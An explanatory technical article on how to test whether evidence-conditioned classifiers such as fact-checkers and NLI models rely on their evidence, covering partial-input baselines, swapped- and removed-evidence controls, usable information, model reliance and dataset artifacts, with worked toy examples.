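# Testing whether a model uses the evidence it is given by removing, restricting and swapping its inputs

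## Classifiers that are given evidence, and why accuracy does not show that they use it

A retrieval-conditioned classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a case after receiving text that a search step found for it. In automated fact-checking, for example, a program finds passages about a claim and a model decides whether they support it. Tools that check a statement about a patient against a medical reference work operate the same way. Developers usually evaluate such a model by its accuracy, meaning how often its labels match the labels people assigned. Accuracy does not show whether the model used the text, because the model can also reach the right label from the wording of the claim, from facts it learned in training, or because one label is far more common than the others. In those cases, the passage shown beside the verdict did not contribute to it.

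Researchers test whether a model uses its evidence by removing the evidence, hiding part of it, swapping it for evidence from another case, or training a second model that never sees it, and then comparing the results. These tests measure different things, and their results are easy to confuse, even though each test takes little work to run and looks self-explanatory.

### A fact-checker as the running example

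*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for the task. Its dataset has 185,445 short claims, which annotators wrote by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and altering them. Each claim has one of three labels: "supported" means that sentences in Wikipedia give strong reason to believe the claim, "refuted" means that they give strong reason to disbelieve it, and "not enough information" covers the rest. A system for the task has two stages. A retriever searches for pages and picks the sentences most similar to the claim, then a verifier takes the claim and those sentences and outputs a label. The tests concern only the verifier, which is the retrieval-conditioned classifier.

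Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" when the evidence is "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer", because people can hold two citizenships and annotators should not rely on their own knowledge of the world. If the evidence is "She was denied Canadian citizenship", the label becomes "refuted". An (invented) sentence about her Canadian passport would make it "supported". The claim is the same in all three cases, so the correct label depends only on the evidence.

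An input channel is one separable part of the input, and the fact-checker has two. The case is the item being judged, here the claim, and the evidence is the outside text supplied for judging it. Much of the research comes from a related task, natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The hypothesis is the case and the premise is the evidence. The full-input model is the model under test, with every channel available to it in training or in its prompt.

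Many current verifiers are general-purpose language models that were not trained for the task. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), for instance, gives three open models a scientific claim and five retrieved sentences, and instructs them to use only those sentences. Accuracy alone does not show whether the models follow this instruction.

### A patient, an article and a claim

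Some classifiers have more than two channels. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, study models that check statements about chest X-rays. The input has three separate channels: one patient's radiology report, a sentence or two from the reference site Radiopaedia, and a short statement such as "cardiomegaly is absent" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart). The first version of the paper, *Case-Grounded Evidence Verification* (2026), calls these the case context, external evidence and structured claim, respectively.

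The label is positive only if two conditions hold together, which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues write as a product:

label = [the report agrees with the claim] × [the evidence supports the claim]

Each bracket is 1 or 0. Suppose a claim that the heart is not enlarged cites a Radiopaedia sentence stating that there is no associated cardiomegaly. For a patient with a normal-sized heart, both brackets are 1 and the claim passes. For a patient with an enlarged heart, the same claim with the same citation fails on the first bracket. If the cited sentence were unrelated to heart size, the claim would fail on the second bracket even for the first patient. A verifier could therefore use the article and ignore the patient, or the reverse, so each channel needs its own test. FEVER has no first bracket because its labels depend only on the claim and the evidence.

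### Ways to be right without reading the evidence

A model can sometimes predict the label from the case alone. When Thorne and colleagues tried out their annotation task, most annotators found it hard to negate a claim without just adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this. Otherwise, "not" might have appeared in many of the false claims, and a model could have scored well by looking for that one word. Such a pattern is called an artifact. It comes from the way a dataset was made and predicts the label without the intended reasoning. Learning algorithms can pick up artifacts because they work on many examples together, but Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people who inspect examples one at a time cannot catch them, because artifacts are visible only in the aggregate.

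The evidence alone can also reveal the verdict. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, describe fact-checking models whose evidence is the top ten snippets from a web search for the claim. The snippets for false claims may differ in tone or origin from those for true claims, so a model could guess the verdict without seeing the claim. But searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" can return the same snippets, and a model that uses only the snippets would then have to give both claims the same verdict.

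A subtler leak is possible in FEVER. Its annotators recorded no evidence for the "not enough information" claims, so Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences to use as evidence in training, either from the page nearest to the claim or from anywhere in Wikipedia. A model could learn to recognise sentences that no annotator picked, which is much easier than judging whether a sentence settles a claim.

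A model can also answer from stored knowledge, meaning facts it learned in training and can use without the evidence (also called parametric knowledge). A large language model very likely knows that Shakira comes from Colombia, so it may answer "refuted" to a claim that contradicts this, whatever passage it is given, or with no passage at all. It scores a point whenever the passage in the dataset also refutes the claim. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) starts from the observation that the final score does not show where an answer came from. Unlike an artifact, stored knowledge does not depend on a flaw in the dataset, and its use may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true. It does matter when the evidence is newer than the model, when it concerns one particular patient, or when the verdict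 is supposed to follow from the document cited for it.

Lastly, a skewed label mix rewards a model for guessing. The FEVER training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 with not enough information, so a program that always answers "supported" would be right on 55% of them. Thorne and colleagues balanced their development and test sets, which brings any constant answer down to a third. Not every dataset has that protection. In AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the open web, "refuted" accounts for nearly 60% of the training labels, according to Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*

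In the same paper, Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, 63 AVeriTeC claims with the same prompt under three conditions. The model was right on 55 claims (87.3%) with the evidence that human annotators had chosen, and on 51 (81.0%) with no evidence. The 87.3% score alone does not show how much the model used the evidence. It could come from a model that reads its evidence carefully, or from one that needed the evidence for a handful of claims and could have classified the rest correctly without it.

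In the third condition, by contrast, the model received passages from a simple keyword search, and accuracy fell to 38.1%, or 24 claims correct. At least 27 verdicts must have changed when it received these passages, so it was certainly not ignoring them. The sample is small, and Usmanova and colleagues use it to argue that retrieval is the bottleneck in fact-checking. The results also support the narrower point that only the comparison between conditions revealed how the passages affected the verdicts.

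### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A dataset here is a collection of triples (*c*, *e*, *y*), where *c* is the case, *e* is the evidence and *y* is the correct label. The full-input model gives the label *f*(*c*, *e*).

**Does the channel carry predictive information?** Predictive information is what a channel *c* reveals about the label in a dataset, whether or not a given model *f* uses it. One way to measure it is by how much the best possible rule that sees only *c* would outperform the best constant answer.

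**Does this model rely on the channel?** Reliance is the extent to which the model's output changes when the channel's content changes. For the evidence, one can measure it as the share of cases in which *f*(*c*, *e*) differs from *f*(*c*, *e′*), where *e′* is some altered evidence. This measure does not use the correct label *y*, so one can calculate it without knowing any right answers. Reliance is also purely behavioural. Xia sets the same limit on evidence use, noting that changes in the score across conditions do not identify the hidden computation behind an individual answer.

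**Does the model draw the right conclusion from the evidence?** This question involves *f*, *e* and *y* together. A verifier that answers "refuted" because of the sentence about the Colombian singer has relied on the evidence but still got the case wrong by the FEVER guidelines. This mistake is common enough to worry developers. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project on the encyclopedic knowledge of language models, forbids it in its fact-checking prompt, which requires the verdict "insufficient", never "refuted", if the evidence does not mention the subject of a claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) counts wrong verdicts on complete evidence separately from errors in which search or selection lost the evidence.

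The oldest of these mistakes is treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. When a model that sees only hypotheses does well on an NLI dataset, this does not show that models given both sentences ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this point in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, with a thought experiment in which a person is trained on examples that contain giveaway cues. Without the context, the person has to use the cues, but with the full input, the person may well learn to do the task properly. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) likewise warns that, for models that judge why an AI agent failed, success on part of the input proves that a cue exists but not that a given judge follows it.

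Inferring the answer to the third question from the answer to the second is no safer. Claude's verdicts changed a great deal when it was given the keyword-search passages, mostly away from the correct label. Scoring against the dataset's labels cannot distinguish two possible explanations for this. The model may have misjudged good passages, or it may have correctly judged poor passages to be insufficient and answered "not enough information" where the dataset's label, based on better evidence, was "refuted".

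### The designs

The tests differ in which channels the model has in training and which it has in the test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) describe the first four designs below in these terms in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*; restricted inputs are a fifth.

| Design | Channels in training | Channels in the test | The Shakira claim in the test | What it bears on |
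|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-input model | Case and evidence | Case and evidence | Claim with the sentence on the refused citizenship | Accuracy, from whatever source |
| Case-only or evidence-only baseline | One channel | The same channel | Claim alone, or sentence alone | Predictive information in the dataset |
| Removed-evidence control | Case and evidence | Case, with the evidence gone | Claim with an empty evidence field | Reliance on the evidence |
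| Swapped-evidence control | Case and evidence | Case, with evidence from another example | Claim with a sentence on Los Angeles County | Reliance on the evidence |
| Restricted input | Usually case and evidence | Both, one or both of them reduced | Claim and sentence with Shakira's name hidden | Reliance on the hidden part |

A case-only baseline is a separate model trained and tested on only the case, and an evidence-only baseline is one trained and tested on only the evidence. Elazar and colleagues stress that we cannot learn what the full-input model does from such a baseline, because it is a different model. The other three controls leave the full-input model unchanged and alter its input. In the removed-evidence control, the experimenter deletes, blanks or masks the evidence.

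The swapped-evidence control replaces an example's evidence with evidence from another example, the donor. For instance, the claim that Shakira is Canadian could be paired with a sentence describing Los Angeles County as the most populous in the USA, taken from the evidence for a FEVER claim about the Rodney King riots. That sentence has no bearing on whether Shakira is Canadian, so the correct answer after the swap is the default label, which is the right one when the evidence is irrelevant. The default label is "not enough information" in FEVER, "neutral" in three-way NLI, and "no answer" in question answering. A model that still answers "refuted" cannot have got that answer from the passage. Elazar and colleagues base their proposed attentiveness test on this idea.

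Restricting an input, for example by hiding names or sentences, limits a source of information without removing it. If the experimenter replaces Shakira's name with the same placeholder in both the claim and the passage, the model can make little use of its stored knowledge about her, but the passage still contains enough information to judge the claim.

The literature does not always use separate names for these tests. Usmanova and colleagues report "claim-only" results both for small models that they trained on claims and for language models that they prompted without evidence. The results for the small trained models are case-only baselines, while those for the prompted models are removed-evidence controls if the same model is also run with evidence. Claude's 81.0% is one of these controls. Usmanova and colleagues did not train Claude on AVeriTeC claims, so its score may depend more on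 stored knowledge than a small trained baseline's would.

If the verdicts do not change when the evidence does, the model may be ignoring its evidence, or a bug may have kept feeding it the original passages. Any design that alters an input can therefore include a positive control, which is a condition with a known effect, run to show that the test could have detected an effect. For the fact-checker, the experimenter might run the same altered inputs through a trivial program that answers "refuted" whenever the passage contains the word "denied", after checking that the alteration removes that word from some passages. If the test registers no change there either, the real model's unchanged verdicts do not show that it ignores its evidence.

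## What the controls can show in principle

The theory of usable information covers what baselines measure in a dataset, while the theory of model reliance covers what altered inputs show about one trained model. The two are easiest to compare in examples small enough to work out by hand, where the result of nearly every control can be calculated exactly.

### Usable information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a label with three equally common values has 1.585 bits. The mutual information between an input and a label is the number of bits by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label. This quantity assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have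 high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because infinite computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot. Similarly, a passage in a script that a fact-checking model cannot read is useless to the model, even though it has as much mutual information with the verdict as a faithful translation.

Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of models, V. The family might be all the classifiers that one can get by fine-tuning a particular language model, meaning training it further on the task. They score each model by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that is certain and right loses 0 bits, one that gives the right label a probability of one half loses 1 bit, and a model that is confidently wrong loses many. With capital letters for quantities that vary across a dataset, so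 that Y is the label and X is any input, the definitions are:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected log loss that models in V can reach when they receive X

H_V(Y) = the same, when they receive a blank input

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last line is the usable information that X has about Y. If V contains every possible function, it equals the mutual information. For smaller families, processing an input can increase the usable information. Decrypting a message or translating a passage does this, although neither step can create information in Shannon's sense.

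Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the definition into a procedure. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on empty strings with the same labels. The second copy can learn only how common each label is. The difference between the two log losses on held-out examples estimates the usable information. For the language model BERT and SNLI, a large NLI dataset whose three labels are about equally common, their figures average 1.19 bits for the full input. The hypothesis alone gives 0.57 bits, and the premise alone gives almost none, because many examples share the same premise.

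Log loss, measured in bits, can reveal information that accuracy misses. The chest X-ray label is positive only if two conditions both hold. If each holds independently half the time, three quarters of the labels are negative. A model that is given only one condition can reach at most 75% accuracy, the same as always answering "negative". Its log loss still improves by 0.31 bits, because half the time that condition fails and the label must be negative.

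Estimates of usable information are sensitive to a model's overconfidence. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten rounds. By the last round, the estimate was at its lowest for all four, although accuracy had barely fallen. Overtraining a model can therefore make its input look less informative than it is.

### What the evidence adds to the case

A developer of a fact-checker wants to know how much the evidence adds for a model that already has the claim. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the theory to cover this. With C for the case and E for the evidence, their quantity is:

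I_V(E → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, E)

The case-only baseline estimates the first term and the full-input model estimates the second, so the gap between their log losses estimates how much the evidence adds. For BERT on SNLI, the gap is about 0.62 bits. The premise is useless on its own, but it supplies more than half of the usable information when combined with the hypothesis.

Comparing the evidence-only baseline with the case-only baseline does not measure how much the evidence adds to the case, because the evidence-only baseline can score far below the case-only one even when the evidence adds a great deal. Hewitt and colleagues described a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from the internal layers of a language model. Earlier studies had scored one probe on a deep layer and another on the plain word embeddings, then subtracted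 the second score from the first. A layer that encoded only what the embeddings lacked could score below zero by this method, despite contributing new information. When Hewitt and colleagues instead gave the probe the layer and the embeddings together, the part-of-speech information credited to the top layer of the model ELMo rose from 0.16 to 0.20 bits.

The answer also depends on V, and Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the inputs relate to the label. A richer family can raise or lower the measured value of the evidence. Suppose the label depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ. Logistic regression on the two inputs cannot express this, so the evidence adds 0 bits for that family, while a small neural network can extract the full bit. By contrast, a language model that has stored Shakira's nationality can predict the label better from the claim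 alone, which lowers H_V(Y | C) and leaves less for the passage to add. A statement that the evidence adds 0.1 bits is therefore incomplete without the name of the model. Both terms of the subtraction should also use the same family, since otherwise the gap includes the difference between two kinds of model.

### Reliance of one fixed model

H_V is a property of the best models in a family. To measure the reliance of a single model, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, hold a model *f* fixed and exchange one feature between examples. If the feature is the evidence, their definition of model reliance reads:

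e_orig(f) = expected loss of *f* on the original examples (C, E, Y)

e_switch(f) = expected loss of *f* on (C, E′, Y), where E′ comes from another example drawn at random

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

A value of 2 means that the loss doubles when the evidence is scrambled, and a value of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the loss. This is the swapped-evidence control under another name. The older version of the method, permutation importance, shuffles the feature once at random. Fisher and colleagues average over all *n*(*n* − 1) ways of pairing one example's feature with the rest of another example. They also allow the difference e_switch − e_orig in place of the ratio, which is undefined for a model that makes no errors.

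Model reliance counts only changes that affect the loss, whereas reliance as defined earlier counts every change in the output. The two measures can disagree, for example when the labels are pure coin flips and the model copies an equally random bit from the evidence. The model is wrong half the time both before and after a random swap, so MR is 1, yet the swap changes its output in half of the cases. An experimenter who looks only at accuracy would miss that the model follows its evidence closely.

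Fisher and colleagues also discuss the common procedure of retraining a model without a feature and comparing the losses, as one does with a case-only baseline. They call the result algorithm reliance because the two models share only the training algorithm. Like Elazar and colleagues, they do not accept it as a measure of how much either model relies on the feature.

Fisher and colleagues argue that equally accurate models can rely on different features. They call a set of models that all predict about equally well a Rashomon set, and they look at the lowest and highest model reliance on a feature within it. If even the lowest value is high, every good model must use the feature, and if the highest value is low, no good model depends on it much. Otherwise, the range doesn't show how much a particular model relies on the feature, and that model has to be tested directly.

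Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending that they could not inspect. From models that reproduced its scores fairly well, they concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relied on these features as much as COMPAS did. Such ranges can also be unstable when the data change slightly, as *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports of the existing importance measures for Rashomon sets. A fact-checker's developers have the model itself, so they can test it directly.

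### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

How much good models can differ depends on how the information is spread over the channels. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, call information redundant if either channel alone supplies it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it takes both together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate redundancy and synergy with letters. Two letters with the same plain message are redundant. An encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it are synergistic, since neither conveys the message alone.

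Let R stand for the redundant part, U_C and U_E for the parts unique to the case and to the evidence, and S for the synergy. In the notation of mutual information, Williams and Beer's scheme gives:

I(C; Y) = R + U_C

I(E; Y) = R + U_E

I(C, E; Y) = R + U_C + U_E + S

Subtracting the first line from the third leaves U_E + S, which is what the evidence adds to the case. A full-input model can therefore beat a case-only baseline when the evidence reveals the label by itself or when the model has to combine the evidence with the case.

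The evidence-only baseline helps, but often not enough, because there are still only three equations for four unknowns (*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, 2025). Suppose the case alone provides 0.6 bits, the evidence alone 0.5 and the two together 0.9. If no part can be negative, the bounds in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) put R between 0.2 and 0.5 bits. The 0.3 bits that the evidence adds to the case are all unique to the evidence if R is 0.2, and all synergy if R is 0.5.

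Determining the missing unknown requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. Williams and Beer proposed a measure, but critics soon noticed that it assigns a full bit of redundancy to two independent coin flips when the target is the pair of results. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since then and report that some of the desired properties are mutually incompatible. An older quantity, interaction information, avoids the choice by computing only synergy minus redundancy (S − R), but Williams and Beer show that it can be zero in a system with half a bit of each.

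Sometimes the baselines settle the matter anyway. On SNLI, the premise alone gives BERT almost no usable information about the label, so R and U_E must both be close to zero, and nearly all of the 0.62 bits that the premise adds are synergy. The decomposition strictly applies to mutual information, so this carries over to BERT's usable information only by analogy. The result is reassuring about the dataset, because the premise alone does not reveal the label, but it does not show what a particular BERT model does with the 0.57 bits available in the hypothesis.

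### Three toy worlds

In each of the following worlds, C and E are single bits that are 0 or 1 equally often, and the label Y is also a bit.

In **World 1 (two copies)**, C = E = Y, so the case and the evidence always give the same answer. A fact-checking dataset would look like this if every false claim contained a giveaway word and every passage paired with a false claim contained "denied". Models with perfect accuracy here include a case reader, which outputs C, and an evidence reader, which outputs E.

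**World 2: the evidence determines the verdict.** Y = E, and C is an unrelated coin flip. The verdict can be predicted from the passages alone, and the claims add no information.

**In World 3, predicting Y requires both the claim and the evidence.** Y = C XOR E, so Y is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. For example, C could be whether the claim contains "not", and E whether the passage reports that Shakira was denied citizenship or that she received it. The denial refutes "Shakira is Canadian" and supports "Shakira is not Canadian". If the passage reports that she received citizenship, both verdicts flip. Feng and colleagues built a similar pattern into real NLI data using pairs of code words.

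The table gives accuracy under each control, always scored against the original label. Donors are drawn at random. The table omits restricted inputs because a single bit cannot be reduced without removing it.

| Control | World 1, case reader | World 1, evidence reader | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-input model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Case-only baseline | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
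| Evidence-only baseline | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Swapped evidence | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Swapped case | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Removed evidence | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| What the evidence adds to the case | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Kind of information | Redundant | Redundant | Unique to the evidence | Synergistic |

Some models score 50% under swapping because a random donor has the same bit as the original half the time. If the experimenter picked only donors with the opposite bit, these models would score 0%. In worlds 2 and 3, the rule for Y also covers the new pairs, and a model scored against the label the rule gives each new pair would still be right every time. The lower scores therefore don't mean that the models have started to make mistakes.

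### What the baselines leave open

In world 1, both baselines score 100% whichever model is under test, so they cannot distinguish the case reader from the evidence reader. The evidence reader uses only the evidence, even though the evidence adds 0 bits of information beyond the case in this world.

A gap between the full-input model and the case-only baseline is more informative. A model whose output never changes with the evidence uses only the case, so it cannot beat the best case-only rule. In worlds 2 and 3 that rule gets 50%, so any model that scores higher must be using the evidence for at least some cases. With real data the inference is weaker, because a trained baseline may do worse than the best case-only rule, particularly if it is smaller than the full-input model or has less stored knowledge.

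Measures of reliance and measures of information can thus disagree in either direction. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives general counterexamples of both kinds. In some, a feature is unrelated to the label on its own but permuting it makes predictions worse, as in world 3. In others, the feature is related to the label but permuting it has no effect, as with the case reader's treatment of the evidence in world 1.

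### What a drop under swapping leaves open

Swapping the evidence brings three of the four models down to 50%, but only one of them, the model in world 3, combines its inputs. The other two copy the evidence. A fact-checker could therefore show a large drop even if it only looks for "denied" in the passage and ignores the claim. Swapping the case distinguishes the two kinds of model, because those that copy the evidence stay at 100% while the model in world 3 falls to 50% again.

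Even a drop in accuracy under both swaps shows only that the output depends on both channels. In World 1, C and E never differ, so a model's output for pairs in which they do has no effect on its accuracy on the original data. This allows two more perfect models, one that outputs 1 only if both bits are 1 and one that outputs 1 if either is. Both score 75% under either swap, although one channel would have been enough for the task. Hessel and Lee's additive projection tests whether a model's accuracy also depends on the interaction between channels, by replacing the model with a sum of separate scores for each channel.

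A well-known objection to swapping is based on the freedom that these models have. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that swapping the values of one of two dependent features forces the model to extrapolate to inputs unlike anything in its training data. If a model's features include sex and pregnancy, for example, permuting pregnancy produces pregnant men. They tested this on simulated data with ten features whose true importance was known. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation made random forests and neural networks, but not linear models, appear to rely on those two more than on other equally important features.

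How much this objection matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Hooker and Mentch judge the scores against the process that generated the data, and by that standard the scores were wrong. Another experimenter might ask which channel a verifier would follow if the claim's wording and the passage conflicted. That question is about unfamiliar pairs, so the model's response to them is the right thing to measure. But the training data in world 1 do not determine that response. Two training runs with identical accuracy could produce models that follow different channels, so a result for one model should not be assumed to hold for another.

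Hooker and Mentch recommend, among other remedies, permuting a feature only in ways that preserve its relation to the others. In the toy worlds, this means taking evidence only from donors with the same case, which avoids strange inputs. In worlds 2 and 3 the models still fall to 50%. In world 1, donors with the same case also have the same evidence, so nothing changes, every perfect model keeps its 100%, and the test no longer distinguishes the case reader from the evidence reader. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the same pattern for pairs of highly dependent features, which can each look important under ordinary permutation but have very low conditional importance.

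### Why removal has no defined result

The models in the toy worlds are defined only for pairs of bits, and nothing in the training data determines what they output when the evidence is missing. For example, two versions of the evidence reader in world 1 could both copy the evidence whenever there is some, but when the field is blank, one outputs 0 and the other falls back on the case. Removing the evidence leaves the first with 50% accuracy and the second with 100%. The second model still follows the evidence alone whenever it has any, so its 100% accuracy without evidence doesn't show that it ignores evidence. Claude's high accuracy without evidence on the AVeriTeC claims could have the same explanation.

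Blanking out the evidence can also make a model appear to depend on content that never affected its answers. For example, if a case reader outputs 0 whenever its input contains an unfamiliar blank, its accuracy drops to 50% even if it had always ignored what the evidence said.

Usable information avoids the difficulty because the model is chosen separately for each condition. Xu and colleagues require every family V to satisfy a condition called optional ignorance: for any prediction that a model in V can make, V must also contain a model that makes that prediction for every input, including a blank one. H_V(Y) is then the loss of the best model for blank inputs, which need not be the best model for real inputs. A removed-evidence control must instead run the same model on both.

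Experimenters therefore have to decide what "removed" means. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) compares 26 explanation methods. Some replace a feature with a neutral value, some average over many possible values, and some train a separate model for each set of features. These choices can give different answers for the same model. In world 3, if a blank is coded as 0, the model treats it as a passage with E = 0 and outputs C. Averaging over both values of E instead gives an even split between 0 and 1.

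The same decision comes up with large models. In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about music videos from pictures and sound. They split the information behind the models' decisions, rather than behind the correct labels, into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. The models could not always run without one of the streams, so Fang and colleagues replaced that stream's internal representation with random noise of the same average and spread. Even on questions designed to need both streams, information unique to one of them dominated the decisions, and the models relied more on the pictures. This result depends partly on how the models respond to noise, so Fang and colleagues also shuffled each stream between examples, which gives the model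 real video or sound from the wrong clip. Shuffling also indicated that the pictures mattered more.

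## Models retrained on one channel: case-only and evidence-only baselines

To find out how much one channel reveals about the labels, researchers train a second model on that channel alone. Feng and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep, such as the claim.
2. Cut every example in the training set and the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training set.
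4. Test it on the reduced test set.

The training in step 3 distinguishes a baseline from a test on the finished full-input model. The new model was trained only on reduced inputs, so a missing passage cannot disrupt its predictions, and it could learn any artifacts in the channel from a whole training set.

### What to compare the score with

A baseline's accuracy is hard to interpret without the share of the most common label and the accuracy of a full-input model. The table gives both figures for five of the ten NLI datasets on which Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained models that received only the hypothesis (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018).

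| Dataset | Origin of the examples | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best reported model with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| SciTail | Crowd workers labelled ready-made pairs | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| Add-one RTE | Crowd workers labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Semantic Proto-Roles | Automatic conversion from another task | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
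| Definite Pronoun Resolution | Automatic conversion from another task | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The hypothesis-only model scored 85.3% on Add-one RTE by giving every example the most common label, so this score provides no information about the hypotheses. Its score on SNLI was lower, but twice what it would have got by always choosing the most common label. On Semantic Proto-Roles, it beat the best published result for models given both sentences.

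On Definite Pronoun Resolution, the hypothesis-only baseline did no better than chance, but neither did the best model given both sentences, so the baseline's failure doesn't show that the task requires the premise. The dataset consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. For example, the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" is paired with a true hypothesis in which the dogs are obedient and a false one in which the people are. A human reader can tell which is true without the premise, and Poliak and colleagues expected the dataset to suit a hypothesis-only model especially well. Their model, a recurrent neural network, was evidently too weak to tell the hypotheses apart.

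A baseline should therefore use a model as strong as the full-input one. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports claim-only accuracies on FEVER ranging from 54.1% for an older network with random word vectors to 61.7% for BERT. Anyone who compared the weaker baseline with a full-input BERT would attribute to the evidence nearly eight points of accuracy that BERT can get from the claims alone.

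### Hypothesis-only results in language inference

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced the SNLI result to the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Many workers used the same few tricks. For a true sentence they replaced "dog" with "animal", for a possible one they added a purpose or a cause, and for a false one they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged this. Their example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. Length was also a clue, as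 about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

A simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words could exploit these habits. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources. Always choosing the most common label on MultiNLI would score about 35%.

Gururangan and colleagues then used the hypothesis-only classifier to split each test set into easy examples, which it got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. They ran three of the best NLI models of the time on both parts. On SNLI, the most accurate of the three scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

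The numbers do not fully support this conclusion. A model that used only the same cues as the baseline would have scored close to zero on the hard examples, because they were chosen so that those cues point to a wrong label. The model scored 72.7% on them, so it made considerable use of the premise. The 21-point drop is what one would expect from a model that follows the cues when it can, but a model that always uses both sentences could also show a drop if examples with typical wording are easier for it.

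Since 2018, hypothesis-only baselines have become a routine check on new datasets, as Poliak and colleagues recommended. Repairing a dataset that fails the check is harder. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the easy examples but warned that this can create new artifacts. Deleting all the contradictions that contain "no", for instance, makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

Having language models write the examples does not solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) and its successor, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), asked three models to write NLI hypotheses. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI was right on 72% of SNLI examples written by people and 88% of those written by GPT-4. The classifier had never trained on GPT-4's sentences, so GPT-4 must have used many of the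 same giveaways as the crowd workers, and more consistently. Some researchers now build the baseline into training. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model estimates the bias that the full-input model should avoid.

### Claim-only results in fact-checking

FEVER's designers tried to stop annotators from negating claims with a plain "not", but Schuster and colleagues found that the annotators negated them anyway, often in other words. In the training set, 83% of occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, as are 88% of "failed to" and 90% of "yet to". These patterns explain much of the claim-only BERT's 61.7% accuracy on a development set where always giving the same answer scores 33.3%.

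Stored knowledge could also explain the baseline's success, since BERT was trained on Wikipedia, the source of the claims. To estimate how much it contributed, Schuster and colleagues trained an older network twice. The network reached 57.3% with word vectors learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and 54.1% with random vectors. They therefore conjectured that knowledge was not the main reason. That is plausible for the network they tested, but it does not carry over to current language models, which store far more facts than a table of word vectors.

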